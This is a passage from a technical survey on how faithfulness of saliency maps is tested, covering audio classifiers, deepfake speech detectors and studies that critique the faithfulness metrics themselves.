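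Even true silence isn't a neutral input for a network. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) replaced the entire spectrograms of 1,100 AudioSet clips with a fill and recorded what three classifiers predicted. AudioSet is a large collection with 527 sound classes. The classifiers were the Audio Spectrogram Transformer and two versions of a convolutional network, PANNs. One of the PANNs versions had been trained on spectrograms with random stretches of time and frequency blanked out.

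| Classifier | Top class with zeros (confidence) | Most common top class with noise (confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Spectrogram Transformer | Silence (0.61) | White noise (0.47) |
| PANNs, ordinary training | Silence (0.33) | White noise (0.34) |
| PANNs, trained with blanked-out parts | Music (0.19) | Static (0.23) |

A third fill, the average level at each frequency, led the transformer to predict "mains hum" for 857 of the 1,100 clips.

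García-Peguinho and colleagues then replaced about half of each spectrogram on average. If restoring cells only moved the logits from their values for the fill toward their original values, the logits would stay on the straight line between the two. Instead, the part of the movement perpendicular to that line was 41 to 77 percent as long as the whole movement. For example, suppose the logits for "dog" and "static" are (0, 0) for the fill and (4, 0) for the original, and restoring half the cells gives (2, 1.5). The movement has a length of 2.5, and the perpendicular part has a length of 1.5, or 60 percent. (The part along the line is 80 percent. The two don't add up to 100 because they are ratios of lengths.) A deletion test that records only the "dog" logit misses the perpendicular part.

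Some sideways movement would occur even with a perfect fill, because a mask can remove the sound of a dog and leave the music behind it, and the logits should then move towards music. But the direction also depended on the fill, so the recording alone can't explain it. Training with blanked-out parts greatly reduced the sideways movement when most of the spectrogram was zero, but made little difference for the other fills. This training therefore seems to help mainly with the kind of gap used in training.

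A baseline can be something other than silence. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to the internal speech representations of synthetic-voice detectors. They used the average representation of genuine speech as the baseline because they considered a baseline of zeros off-distribution. Their maps therefore show how a recording differs from typical genuine speech. This is a sensible comparison for a detector, but the average of many vowels, consonants and pauses may be unlike any real sound.

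### Frequency bands in machine sounds

Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, compared saliency maps with the measured effect of removing parts of the spectrum. Their network detects unusual machine sounds. It trains only on normal recordings and turns each spectrogram into a list of numbers. The anomaly score of a new recording depends on how far its list lies from those of normal recordings. The test covered 14 types of machine, from fans to toy trains:

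1. Divide the range from 0 to 8,000 hertz into five equal bands.
2. Average the map's scores within each band.
3. Set one band at a time to zero and record how far the anomaly score changes, in either direction.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the averages and the changes.

| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest for a machine | Highest for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 (toy drone) | 0.976 (fan) |
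| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 (toy train) | 0.922 (toy car) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 (valve) | 0.949 (grinder) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 (bandsaw) | 0.751 (valve) |

Occlusion, which doesn't use gradients, covers small patches of the spectrogram one at a time and scores each by the change in output. The test does nearly the same thing with larger patches, so occlusion has a built-in advantage, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge. Its result of 0.884 is better understood as a measure of how well the effects of removing small patches predict the effects of removing large ones.

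The correlations for the gradient methods are also hard to interpret. With only five bands, a random ranking reaches a correlation of 0.5 or more 22.5 percent of the time, so a result for one recording is weak evidence. Averaging over many recordings helps, but some published p-values look wrong. SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.751 for valves has a p-value of 0.542, while its correlation of 0.090 for bandsaws has a p-value of 0.000.

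Loudness could explain part of the agreement. The low and middle bands usually contain the most energy, and all four methods mostly highlighted them. Removing the lowest band also hurt detection most on the development machines, lowering the area under the ROC curve from 73.5 to 63.0 percent. A map that only copied the spectrogram's energy might therefore correlate well with the measured effects. Using such a map as a control would show how much the saliency methods add beyond loudness.

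The off-distribution problem is unusually severe here, because an anomaly detector is built to react to unfamiliar input. A spectrogram with an empty band is itself an anomaly, even if the machine was running normally. Buck and colleagues also set *normalised* values to zero, which means silence only if the normalisation doesn't subtract an average. It's also unclear whether they changed only the input, because their overview describes retraining the network without each band, while their formula compares outputs for the original and altered spectrograms. Retraining, as in ROAR, would measure what a different network can do without the band.

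Grad-CAM's reliability varied greatly from machine to machine, and SmoothGrad's averaging brought no visible benefit on this task. The results don't establish the same ranking for ordinary classifiers, since the network outputs a distance rather than a class logit. Because the scoring averages each frequency band over time, a map could mark the right frequencies at the wrong moment and still get a perfect score.

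### Finding sound events in time

Dumpis and Virtanen instead tested whether Integrated Gradients could locate sounds in time. They mixed household sounds, such as speech, dishes and a blender, into ten-second clips with known start and end times for each sound. They trained their classifier, a CNN14 network with a new final layer, only on labels listing the sounds in each clip. They then averaged the absolute Integrated Gradients scores over 0.1-second windows and marked the windows whose average exceeded a threshold. For comparison, they trained two detectors that make a separate prediction for each moment, one using only clip labels and the other using the exact event times.

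| Method | Overlap with event (IoU) | Highest point inside event | Best overlap in the threshold analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 82.6% | 0.39 |
| Detector trained on clip labels | 0.42 | 97.3% | 0.54 |
| Detector trained on event times | 0.45 | 97.9% | 0.65 |
| Random scores | 0.19 | 28.3% | – |
| Loudness | 0.16 | 15.9% | – |

Integrated Gradients recovers some timing information that the classifier never received as a label. How close it comes to a real detector depends on the threshold. The gap looks small in the first column, but with the best threshold for each method, the detectors reach overlaps of 0.54 and 0.65, while Integrated Gradients reaches 0.39. Marking only the top 20 percent of windows, a common choice, lowers its overlap to 0.34.

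The loudness result is suspiciously low. The events were 15 to 25 decibels louder than the background, and no clip had more than three events, so the loudest moment should fall inside the named event in roughly a third of cases or more. The table lists 15.9 percent, about half the rate for random scores. The comparison therefore can't rule out that the map partly follows loudness.

Overlap with event times also doesn't measure faithfulness. The classifier's max pooling over time keeps only the strongest moment of each internal feature, so a faithful map of "speech" might mark a few syllables and skip the rest of the sentence. This would explain why the map's overlap for speech was only 0.32, even though speech was the class the classifier recognised best. Overlap was higher for steady sounds such as an electric shaver (0.67), which change little from moment to moment.

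Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, measured how much such labels matter, using methods that mask parts of the sound instead of computing gradients. One of their networks counted the kick drums in a sequence of drum hits, where most of the energy comes at the start of each hit. The best method ranked almost all the correct segments above the incorrect ones when only the first quarter of a second of each kick counted as correct, but it did worse when the nearly silent end counted too. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, so overlap with event times may still help compare methods even when it understates their accuracy.

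### Agreement between training runs

Shen and colleagues tested whether a method gives the same saliency map after the same classifier is retrained. They fine-tuned wav2vec2, a speech network pretrained on unlabelled recordings, nine times for each of three tasks, changing only the random seed: recognising a speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and understanding a short command. All the classifiers were at least 99 percent accurate. For each pair of runs, they measured how much the two maps' top 20 percent of input elements overlapped. Shuffled maps should share about 20 percent of these top elements by chance.

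They varied three things.

- **Input type.** They computed maps for the waveform, the spectrogram and the output of the network's first convolutional layers. Agreement was mostly below 0.6. The exception was Integrated Gradients on the convolutional output for gender recognition, with a median of about 0.7. The choice of saliency method mattered more than the input type, and Integrated Gradients usually agreed best.
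- **Time unit.** Adding up scores over 20 milliseconds or averaging them over whole words didn't raise agreement much. Masking whole words from the start, which only the methods without gradients can do, raised it considerably for commands.
- **Task.** A command often depends on one or two words, such as "lights", so different runs have little room to disagree. Clues to a speaker's identity or gender run through the whole recording, and masking whole words didn't make the maps reliable for those tasks.

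Averaging over words should cancel random noise in the scores, but it helped surprisingly little, so the differences between maps may be more than noise. Shen and colleagues assume that equally accurate runs from the same starting point rely on similar features, but they also point out that the speaker tasks offer many redundant clues. If one run uses a speaker's vowels and another the consonants, faithful maps of the two runs should differ. Masking the same words in the input to all nine networks and comparing the effects would show whether the networks differ.

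### Phonemes and synthetic speech

Speech can be masked in natural units such as phonemes. When Gupta and colleagues removed whole phonemes, the choice of saliency method made little difference for one of their two speech synthesizers, FastSpeech2, where all six methods had FF scores between 0.34 and 0.40. For the other, Tacotron2, the highest score was almost seven times the lowest.

A phoneme mask covers every frequency for as long as the phoneme lasts, so it can't show that the classifier responded to a hiss at high frequencies or to a faint hum throughout the recording. The phoneme boundaries are also approximate, because they come from a speech recogniser with a phoneme error rate of about 25 percent.

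The maps gave high scores to fricatives such as "s", which Gupta and colleagues say speech synthesizers often get wrong. That makes the maps plausible, but other studies suggest that the pattern depends on the data. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) analysed a different detector with an attention-based method. In fake speech from one dataset, unstressed vowels scored highest. In another dataset, all vowels scored about equally and consonants scored lowest.

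Detectors with similar accuracy can also rely on different cues. Staněk and colleagues examined three detectors built on the same pretrained speech network. Three researchers listened to 100 recordings and labelled the regions with the highest Integrated Gradients scores. These regions were mostly pauses and background sound for one detector, AASIST, and were short stretches of articulated speech for another, CA-MHFA.

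The researchers then altered these cues to check the maps. Replacing the representation of pauses changed AASIST's scores drastically and left CA-MHFA's error rates almost unchanged, consistent with the maps. Contrary to the maps, smoothing over loud phonemes raised AASIST's error rate from 4.1 to 17.8 percent, while that of CA-MHFA, which supposedly relies more on phonemes, stayed at about 5.2 percent. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST reacted to the unnatural edit and that CA-MHFA switched to other consonants. Both explanations are possible, but if they are right, this part of the test can't confirm the maps.

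Stability also differs between networks. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, June 2026), a study of deepfake detectors, found that maps were less stable for the Audio Spectrogram Transformer than for the other two models tested.

### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease can affect speech early on, and a doctor would want to know what a classifier has detected in a patient's voice. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) tested six gradient-based methods on HuBERT, a speech network that takes waveforms as input. The recordings came from 50 patients and 50 healthy people, and the classifier was right 81 percent of the time. The table shows four of the methods, with the maps converted to masks on a spectrogram.

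| Method | Mask mean | Input fidelity | FF | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.017 | 0.83 | 0.004 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.82 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.008 | 0.82 | 0.013 | 0.77 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.002 | 0.83 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

On environmental sounds in white noise, gradient masks this faint kept the predicted class in only 6 to 21 percent of recordings. Here they kept it in more than 80 percent. Having two classes instead of 50 makes this easier. Another possible reason is that HuBERT normalises the output of its first layer, so making a whole recording quieter changes little in the layers above. Keeping only what a faint mask highlights would then preserve the prediction, and removing it would change almost nothing, which would explain the tiny FF scores. Mancini and colleagues attribute those scores to the classifier's low confidence.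 The four masks differ greatly but have nearly the same input fidelity, so these results are weak evidence for the study's conclusion that the maps are faithful. Shuffled masks would be a useful control.

A second test trained a new classifier to detect Parkinson's disease from the saliency maps alone. It reached 89 percent accuracy with Integrated Gradients maps, compared with 82 percent when the original spectrograms were used instead. The maps evidently contain information about the diagnosis, but some of it may be HuBERT's prediction, which a map's overall pattern can reveal. The split between training and test recordings balanced the two diagnoses, but Mancini and colleagues don't mention keeping all of a person's recordings in the same set. If the same people appeared in both sets, the classifier could have recognised their voices rather than symptoms of the disease.

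Most of the maps highlighted high frequencies, possibly because of particular phonemes. The researchers judged the maps hard to interpret and doubted that they would help a specialist.

### Successors of L-MAC

L-MAC, the trained mask generator, masks the spectrogram and turns the result back into sound using the timing information of the original recording. That information comes from the whole mixture, so the masked sound can contain audible artefacts. *LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) produces the waveform directly. It adds SepFormer, a network designed to separate sources in a recording, and feeds it a blend of the classifier's internal activations and the recording itself. Nineteen people rated nine recordings for sound quality and for plausibility, meaning how well the explanation matched the predicted class. They preferred the new method when at least three quarters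 of the blend came from the classifier.

On recordings mixed with a second sound, LMAC-TD had an input fidelity of 0.87 and an FF of 0.41, compared with 0.81 and 0.39 for L-MAC. It was also better with speech in the background and slightly worse on input fidelity with white noise. When the blend contained none of the classifier's activations, input fidelity on the mixed recordings was 0.82 and FF was 0.42. Training against the classifier's outputs is therefore enough to score well, and a high score doesn't show that the explanation uses the classifier's internal features.

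The published advantage is much larger on recordings without a second sound from the dataset, where input fidelity is 0.91 compared with 0.42, but something seems to be wrong with the older methods' figures. Many of them are almost exactly half their values on mixed recordings. The plain gradient's Gini index is 0.39 compared with 0.76, its entropy 5.48 compared with 11.06, and its average drop 15.8 compared with 31.7. A second sound is unlikely to double all of these at once. An averaging error is more likely, though this is an inference from the numbers. The Gini indices between 0.34 and 0.44 for linear spectrograms in the section on sparsity come from the same measurements, so their absolute values are doubtful. Grad-CAM's rank is also doubtful, because it had the lowest index there but scored 0.91 on mixed recordings, above the 0.87 of Integrated Gradients.

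The other successor, LMAC-ZS, explains classifiers that have no fixed list of classes. In *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers*, Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues (2024) applied it to CLAP, which compares a recording with texts such as "this is the sound of a cat" and chooses the closest match. LMAC-ZS also takes the text as input and learns masks that preserve the similarity between the recording and each text. The table compares masks on the mel and linear spectrograms for clean environmental sounds.

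| Method | Mel: mask mean | Mel: input fidelity | Mel: FF | Linear: mask mean | Linear: input fidelity | Linear: FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.039 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.037 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.0095 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| LMAC-ZS | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The input fidelity of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.02 to 0.65 when the representation changed. One likely cause is again what zero represents. If the mel values are logarithmic, as they usually are for this kind of network, zero represents an ordinary loudness rather than silence, and a faint mask moves every cell towards that loudness. The sampling rate also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

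The FF scores for the linear spectrogram can't be measuring the maps' faithfulness. Removing a mask with an average of 0.0001 leaves the recording almost unchanged, yet the reported drop in class probability is 0.78, the same as for masks a thousand times larger. Some processing step probably made the recording unrecognisable whichever mask the test removed.

LMAC-ZS responds to the text prompt. For a recording of a cat and the prompt "glass breaking", its mask was empty, while the map from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, looked the same as for "cat". The training objective encourages empty masks for prompts that don't match the recording, because an empty mask is the easiest way to keep a low similarity low. The Grad-CAM++ result is more informative, because a map that stays the same for unrelated prompts can't explain why CLAP scored one higher than another. The Grad-CAM++ maps also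 barely changed when Paissan and colleagues replaced CLAP's weights with random ones.

### Which findings from images hold for sound

Different tests also conflict for audio classifiers. Grinberg and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring moments of speech with noise, and the detector's error rate rose most when those moments were chosen by GradientSHAP, which averages gradients between random baselines and the input. They then used recordings in which only some passages were fake. GradientSHAP was the only one of four methods to give genuine passages higher average scores than fake ones, though the margin was small, with 40 percent of its total score falling on fake passages, compared with 42 to 45 percent for the others. Bolaños and colleagues found that SHAP was the best method for drum sounds when they removed the top-ranked segments and the worst when they compared the maps with event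 times.

Results for audio classifiers also depend on fills and baselines, and this dependence is harder to manage because zero doesn't always mean silence. In experiments by Bolaños and colleagues, noise was the better fill for drums and zeros were better for AudioSet recordings.

Good results for particular methods carry over less well to audio. Grad-CAM passed the randomization test on photographs in 2018, but its maps of CNN14 and the Grad-CAM++ maps of CLAP hardly changed under randomization. On photographs, averaging over noisy copies gave the best version of Integrated Gradients when ROAD filled the gaps by interpolation. On machine sounds, SmoothGrad had the lowest correlation of the four methods, although that test averaged ordinary gradients and filled the gaps with zeros. Integrated Gradients did moderately well in tests of machine sounds, event times and agreement between runs,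 but none of these tests shows that its scores are accurate for individual cells.

Planted cues have been less common in audio than in images, and the existing examples are simpler. Bolaños and colleagues added coughs to the "happy" recordings in a dataset of emotional speech. A network trained on these recordings detected "happy" much better, with the area under its ROC curve rising from 0.76 to 0.94, so it was probably using the coughs. They used a masking method to reveal this reliance. Gradient maps have passed a similar check with a burst of noise in speech, but a short, isolated burst is easy to locate. A harder test would plant a cue that overlaps other sounds in both time and frequency, since such overlap is where a spectrogram differs most from a photograph.

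## Studies of the metrics themselves

Grad-CAM does better than Integrated Gradients on some of the tests above and worse on others. Some of the tests may be inaccurate, or they may all be accurate but measure different things. To find out which, several research groups have tested the metrics themselves.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two metrics from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, show how accurate tests can disagree. Both start from a set $R$ of input elements that the explanation marks as important. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class, $x^{R}$ the input with only $R$ left, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input without $R$. Then

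$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Low sufficiency values are good because they mean the marked part alone keeps the score. High comprehensiveness values are good because they mean removing the marked part lowers the score. For a binary mask, comprehensiveness is the same as FF.

Suppose an input has two features, A and B, and the explanation is "A". One model outputs 1 if either feature is present, and another outputs 1 only if both are.

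| Model | Full input | Only A | Without A | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (perfect) | 0 (worst) |
| Both features are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (worst) | 1 (perfect) |

Neither test makes a mistake here. Sufficiency measures whether A was enough for the output, and comprehensiveness measures whether the model needed A.

The explanation "A and B" is perfect on both tests for both models. But as with average drop and FF, an explanation can score better on these tests by marking more of the input, so its length must be limited. DeYoung and colleagues either set the length to the average number of words that people marked or average the results over several lengths, from the top 1 percent of words to the top 50 percent.

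The two metrics also conflict on real data. In one of the benchmark's tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, words with high attention weights had better comprehensiveness than random words (0.105 compared with 0.081) but worse sufficiency (0.583 compared with 0.487). The task requires comparing two sentences, so the second model in the table may be the better analogy. DeYoung and colleagues don't favour either metric and consider how to measure faithfulness an open problem.

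### Reliability checks from psychology

Psychologists have a similar problem with personality tests, because nobody knows a person's true score. They distinguish between a test's validity (whether it measures what it should) and its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied reliability checks to three metrics. Two remove pixels in order of relevance, one starting with the most relevant and the other with the least. The third changes one pixel at a time and correlates the drop in the class score with the pixel's saliency. They used one convolutional network, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, four saliency methods and an edge detector that ignores the network.

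They first checked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on different images. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Alpha is 1 if the order is always the same and about 0 if it is random. The highest value for any metric and setting was 0.48, which means about half as much disagreement as random rankings would produce. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. For the single-pixel metric, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

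The metrics could still be accurate for each image, since a method may work better on some images than on others. The average scores were also precise, because they covered 10,000 images. But the low alpha means that a method's average rank poorly predicts whether it gives the best map for a particular image.

They also checked whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the same check and treats such consistency as desirable. But if every method scores well on the same images, the metric may mostly reflect how easily the network loses confidence in an image, regardless of what the map shows.

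The next table shows how strongly the metrics' scores correlated across images. Deep Taylor decomposition is a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Metrics compared | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel and most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Single-pixel and least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
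| Most and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Most relevant first, with two different fills | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The 0.77 for DeepSHAP in the third row probably doesn't show that the two tests agree. A large drop in the score is good on the first test and bad on the second. If the table compares the raw drops, as the definitions suggest, DeepSHAP did well on one test for the same images on which it did badly on the other. This is probably because some images lose their class score whichever pixels are removed.

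The methods' average rankings also reversed. Gradient times input came first when the most relevant pixels were replaced with the average colour. When the least relevant pixels were replaced, it came last and the edge detector was among the best. According to Tomsett and colleagues, this is because edge-like maps rank flat areas of colour last, and replacing those areas removes little information, while signed maps rank the most negative pixels last, and those can matter a great deal.

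These results come from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an example of what can go wrong. Later results are mixed. In *DocXEval*, one faithfulness metric correlated moderately (about 0.5 to 0.65) with several others, while infidelity correlated with none.

### MetaQuantus

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested metrics for two faults that can be detected without knowing the right answer. A metric should hardly change after a disturbance too small to alter the network's prediction, and it should react to one large enough to alter it. Their tool, MetaQuantus, works as follows:

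1. Add small or large random noise to the images, or multiply the network's weights by random numbers.
2. Compute the saliency maps and the metric again.
3. Use a statistical test to compare the scores before and after.
4. Count how often each method keeps its rank after a small disturbance, and how often its score gets worse after a large one.
5. Average the four results into one number between 0 and 1.

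The table shows results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet with three saliency methods.

| Metric | Overall score | Ranks kept, small noise in image | Ranks kept, small noise in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.698 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Weight randomization | 0.697 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gini index | 0.636 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.580 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Pointing game | 0.537 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
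| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.480 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

After a disturbance that left the prediction the same, Faithfulness Correlation ranked the three methods no more consistently than random scores, which would keep a rank one third of the time. This fits the later finding in *HiLRP* that the metric was indistinguishable from noise. Pixel flipping was much more consistent in this test, but on handwritten digits with six methods it kept only 30 percent of the ranks, compared with 17 percent by chance.

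The overall score is harder to interpret. Hedström and colleagues built a useless metric that always returns the same scores. It passes both parts of the small-disturbance check and fails both parts of the other check, so its overall score is 0.5, which is higher than Faithfulness Correlation's. The statistical test also makes a score of 1 almost unreachable. If a metric's scores rise and fall without a trend, the test's p-values average about 0.5, however large the changes are.

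The second check is also questionable for faithfulness metrics. For a linear model, whatever its weights, gradient times input gives each element's exact contribution (with a baseline of zero). Changing the weights changes the prediction and the map, but the new map is as faithful to the new model as the old map was to the old one. A correct metric should therefore give both maps the same score, but MetaQuantus would penalise it for doing so.

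Hedström and colleagues found that metrics of the same kind, such as two faithfulness metrics, scored similarly on the four parts of the check. They contrast this with the low correlations that Tomsett and colleagues reported. But two metrics can be equally reliable and still rank maps in opposite orders. Hedström and colleagues also warn that a reliable metric need not be valid.

### Three choices in every metric

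Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement would remain even if every metric were perfectly reliable. They describe a metric as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the marked part | Fall in the score | Only one comparison |
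| Area over the perturbation curve | Inputs without the top 0, 1, 2, … regions | Fall in the score | Mean |
| Insertion | Blurred image with more and more top pixels restored | Score | Mean |
| Infidelity | Randomly changed inputs | Squared error of the change predicted by the map | Mean |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Inputs without random sets of elements | Fall in the score, paired with the set's total saliency | Correlation |

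They rewrote eight metrics in this form and proved that each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations in the same order as the original. The first two metrics in the table measure the response in the same way and differ only in their comparisons.

A model with four features was constructed to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each map's two highest-scoring features, while infidelity uses the whole map and removes one feature at a time. The model's score is 20 with all four features present, and removing one lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. With only two features kept, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4.

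| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map is the best on one metric. The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it comes last on the other two metrics because features 1 and 2 add almost nothing to the score without the others. The example has no sampling noise, and adding a feature never lowers the score, so the conflict doesn't depend on noise or strange model behaviour. The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how common they are in trained networks.

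Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because faithfulness is only partly specified. A list of marked features could mean that the model needed those features or that they were enough for its prediction. More precise measurement can't settle which claim was intended, so researchers have to justify their choice by how the explanation will be used.

Their framework is limited to metrics that judge an explanation by the model's scores on different inputs, so it excludes tests that change the model, such as ROAR. The metrics they analysed therefore share a standard of accuracy partly because of how they were selected. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal computation would disagree with that standard.

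Shanklin and colleagues illustrate a justified choice with the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the applicant's features, and lists the features that contributed most. The notice should help people see where they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant who only just qualified. The bank's researchers allowed for this option, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

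The purpose of the notice doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. Shapley values give 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the other two. Yet correcting either of the first two would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use is wrong, nothing in the notice gives the applicant a reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason.

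### Combining several metrics

Tomsett and colleagues advise developers of saliency methods to use several metrics, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends choosing diverse ones and reporting where they disagree. Averaging the results is a further step that makes sense if the metrics measure the same thing with independent errors, because the errors then partly cancel.

If the metrics measure different things, the winner depends on which ones we include. In the four-feature example, the second map has the best average rank, 1.67, compared with 2 for the third map and 2.33 for the first. If we add two metrics that rank the maps the same way comprehensiveness does, the third map wins with an average rank of 1.6, compared with 1.8 for the second. Averaging over a library with many removal tests and few other metrics would similarly favor maps that do well on removal tests.

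A combined score can also be a poor target. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) adds a detector to text classifiers that identifies whether the input is a complete text, only the highlighted words or only the rest. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so predictions and explanations usually stay the same. The altered classifier assigns full confidence to the predicted class when given only the highlighted words, and no confidence when given only the remaining words.

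The combined score is the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with the sign of sufficiency reversed so that higher is better for both, and its maximum is 1. On film reviews, the average score rose from 0.14 to 0.78. Randomly chosen words reached 0.77, while the best unaltered method scored 0.37.

An ordinary network contains no such detector, so the manipulation is less of a concern when auditing a fixed model than in a public ranking whose entrants supply their own models. Still, it shows that a high combined score doesn't prove that an explanation is good. Reporting the metrics separately wouldn't prevent the manipulation, but it would keep real conflicts between them visible.

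### Choosing a metric by its purpose

Elisha and colleagues also want the choice of metric to depend on the user's question. Fur texture may explain why a network chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu" but not why it recognised a dog rather than a cat. For the breed question, they remove the highlighted regions step by step and measure how far the probability of "shih-tzu" rises above that of "husky". An ordinary deletion curve would track only the probability of "husky", so it couldn't show whether the regions distinguish the two breeds.

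This approach makes clear what a good score means. Its main weakness is that researchers can choose a purpose after seeing which metric favours their method. Stating the purpose and the metric before the test would prevent this. But even a specific purpose can leave important choices open, as the credit notice shows. A suitable metric may also be too noisy to use, so reliability checks are still necessary.

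### Checking metrics against known answers

*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that metrics usually give only a rough idea of how methods compare when the right answer is unknown, and proposes small test cases with known behaviour. Such cases can expose errors that several metrics share, which averaging the metrics cannot do.

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) applied this idea to the metrics. They trained decision trees to compute a number from pictures of circles, squares and crosses. A tree reaches its output by testing pixels one at a time, so they marked the tested pixels as the explanation and expected the metrics to give it perfect scores.

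| Metric | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics is reliable enough for real use. They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to out-of-distribution inputs.

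But some of the expected scores are doubtful. The best possible score for region perturbation depends on the model, and in the earlier three-region example it is 0.625, not 1. The explanations may also be imperfect, because their weights come from how well each pixel split the training data, which need not match its effect on a particular picture. For example, if both branches after a pixel's test lead to the same output, the pixel has no effect but is still part of the explanation. The study is therefore better evidence that the metrics are sensitive to the background than that they are wrong by the amounts in the table.

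Checking a metric against known answers also requires simple models or artificial tasks. Tomsett and colleagues tried this early on and found that the results didn't predict what happened with more complex models and datasets. These checks are therefore more useful for finding bad metrics than for confirming that a metric is good.

### Dropping the general notion of faithfulness

If every verdict on faithfulness depends on three choices, one could stop calling maps faithful and report only specific results, such as "blurring the top 10 percent of pixels lowers the logit by 4". Such results are easier to check, and they separate evidence that a region was sufficient for the model's output from evidence that it was necessary. Shanklin and colleagues cite researchers who doubt whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for graph neural networks.

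Shanklin and colleagues keep the general notion of faithfulness because every specific version must meet its requirement that the explanation be true of the model. A lender who refuses someone because of a protected characteristic, such as race, but gives an innocuous reason violates this requirement under any version. Without the general notion, a list of test results also gives no reason to prefer a deletion test to a survey of which maps people find convincing.
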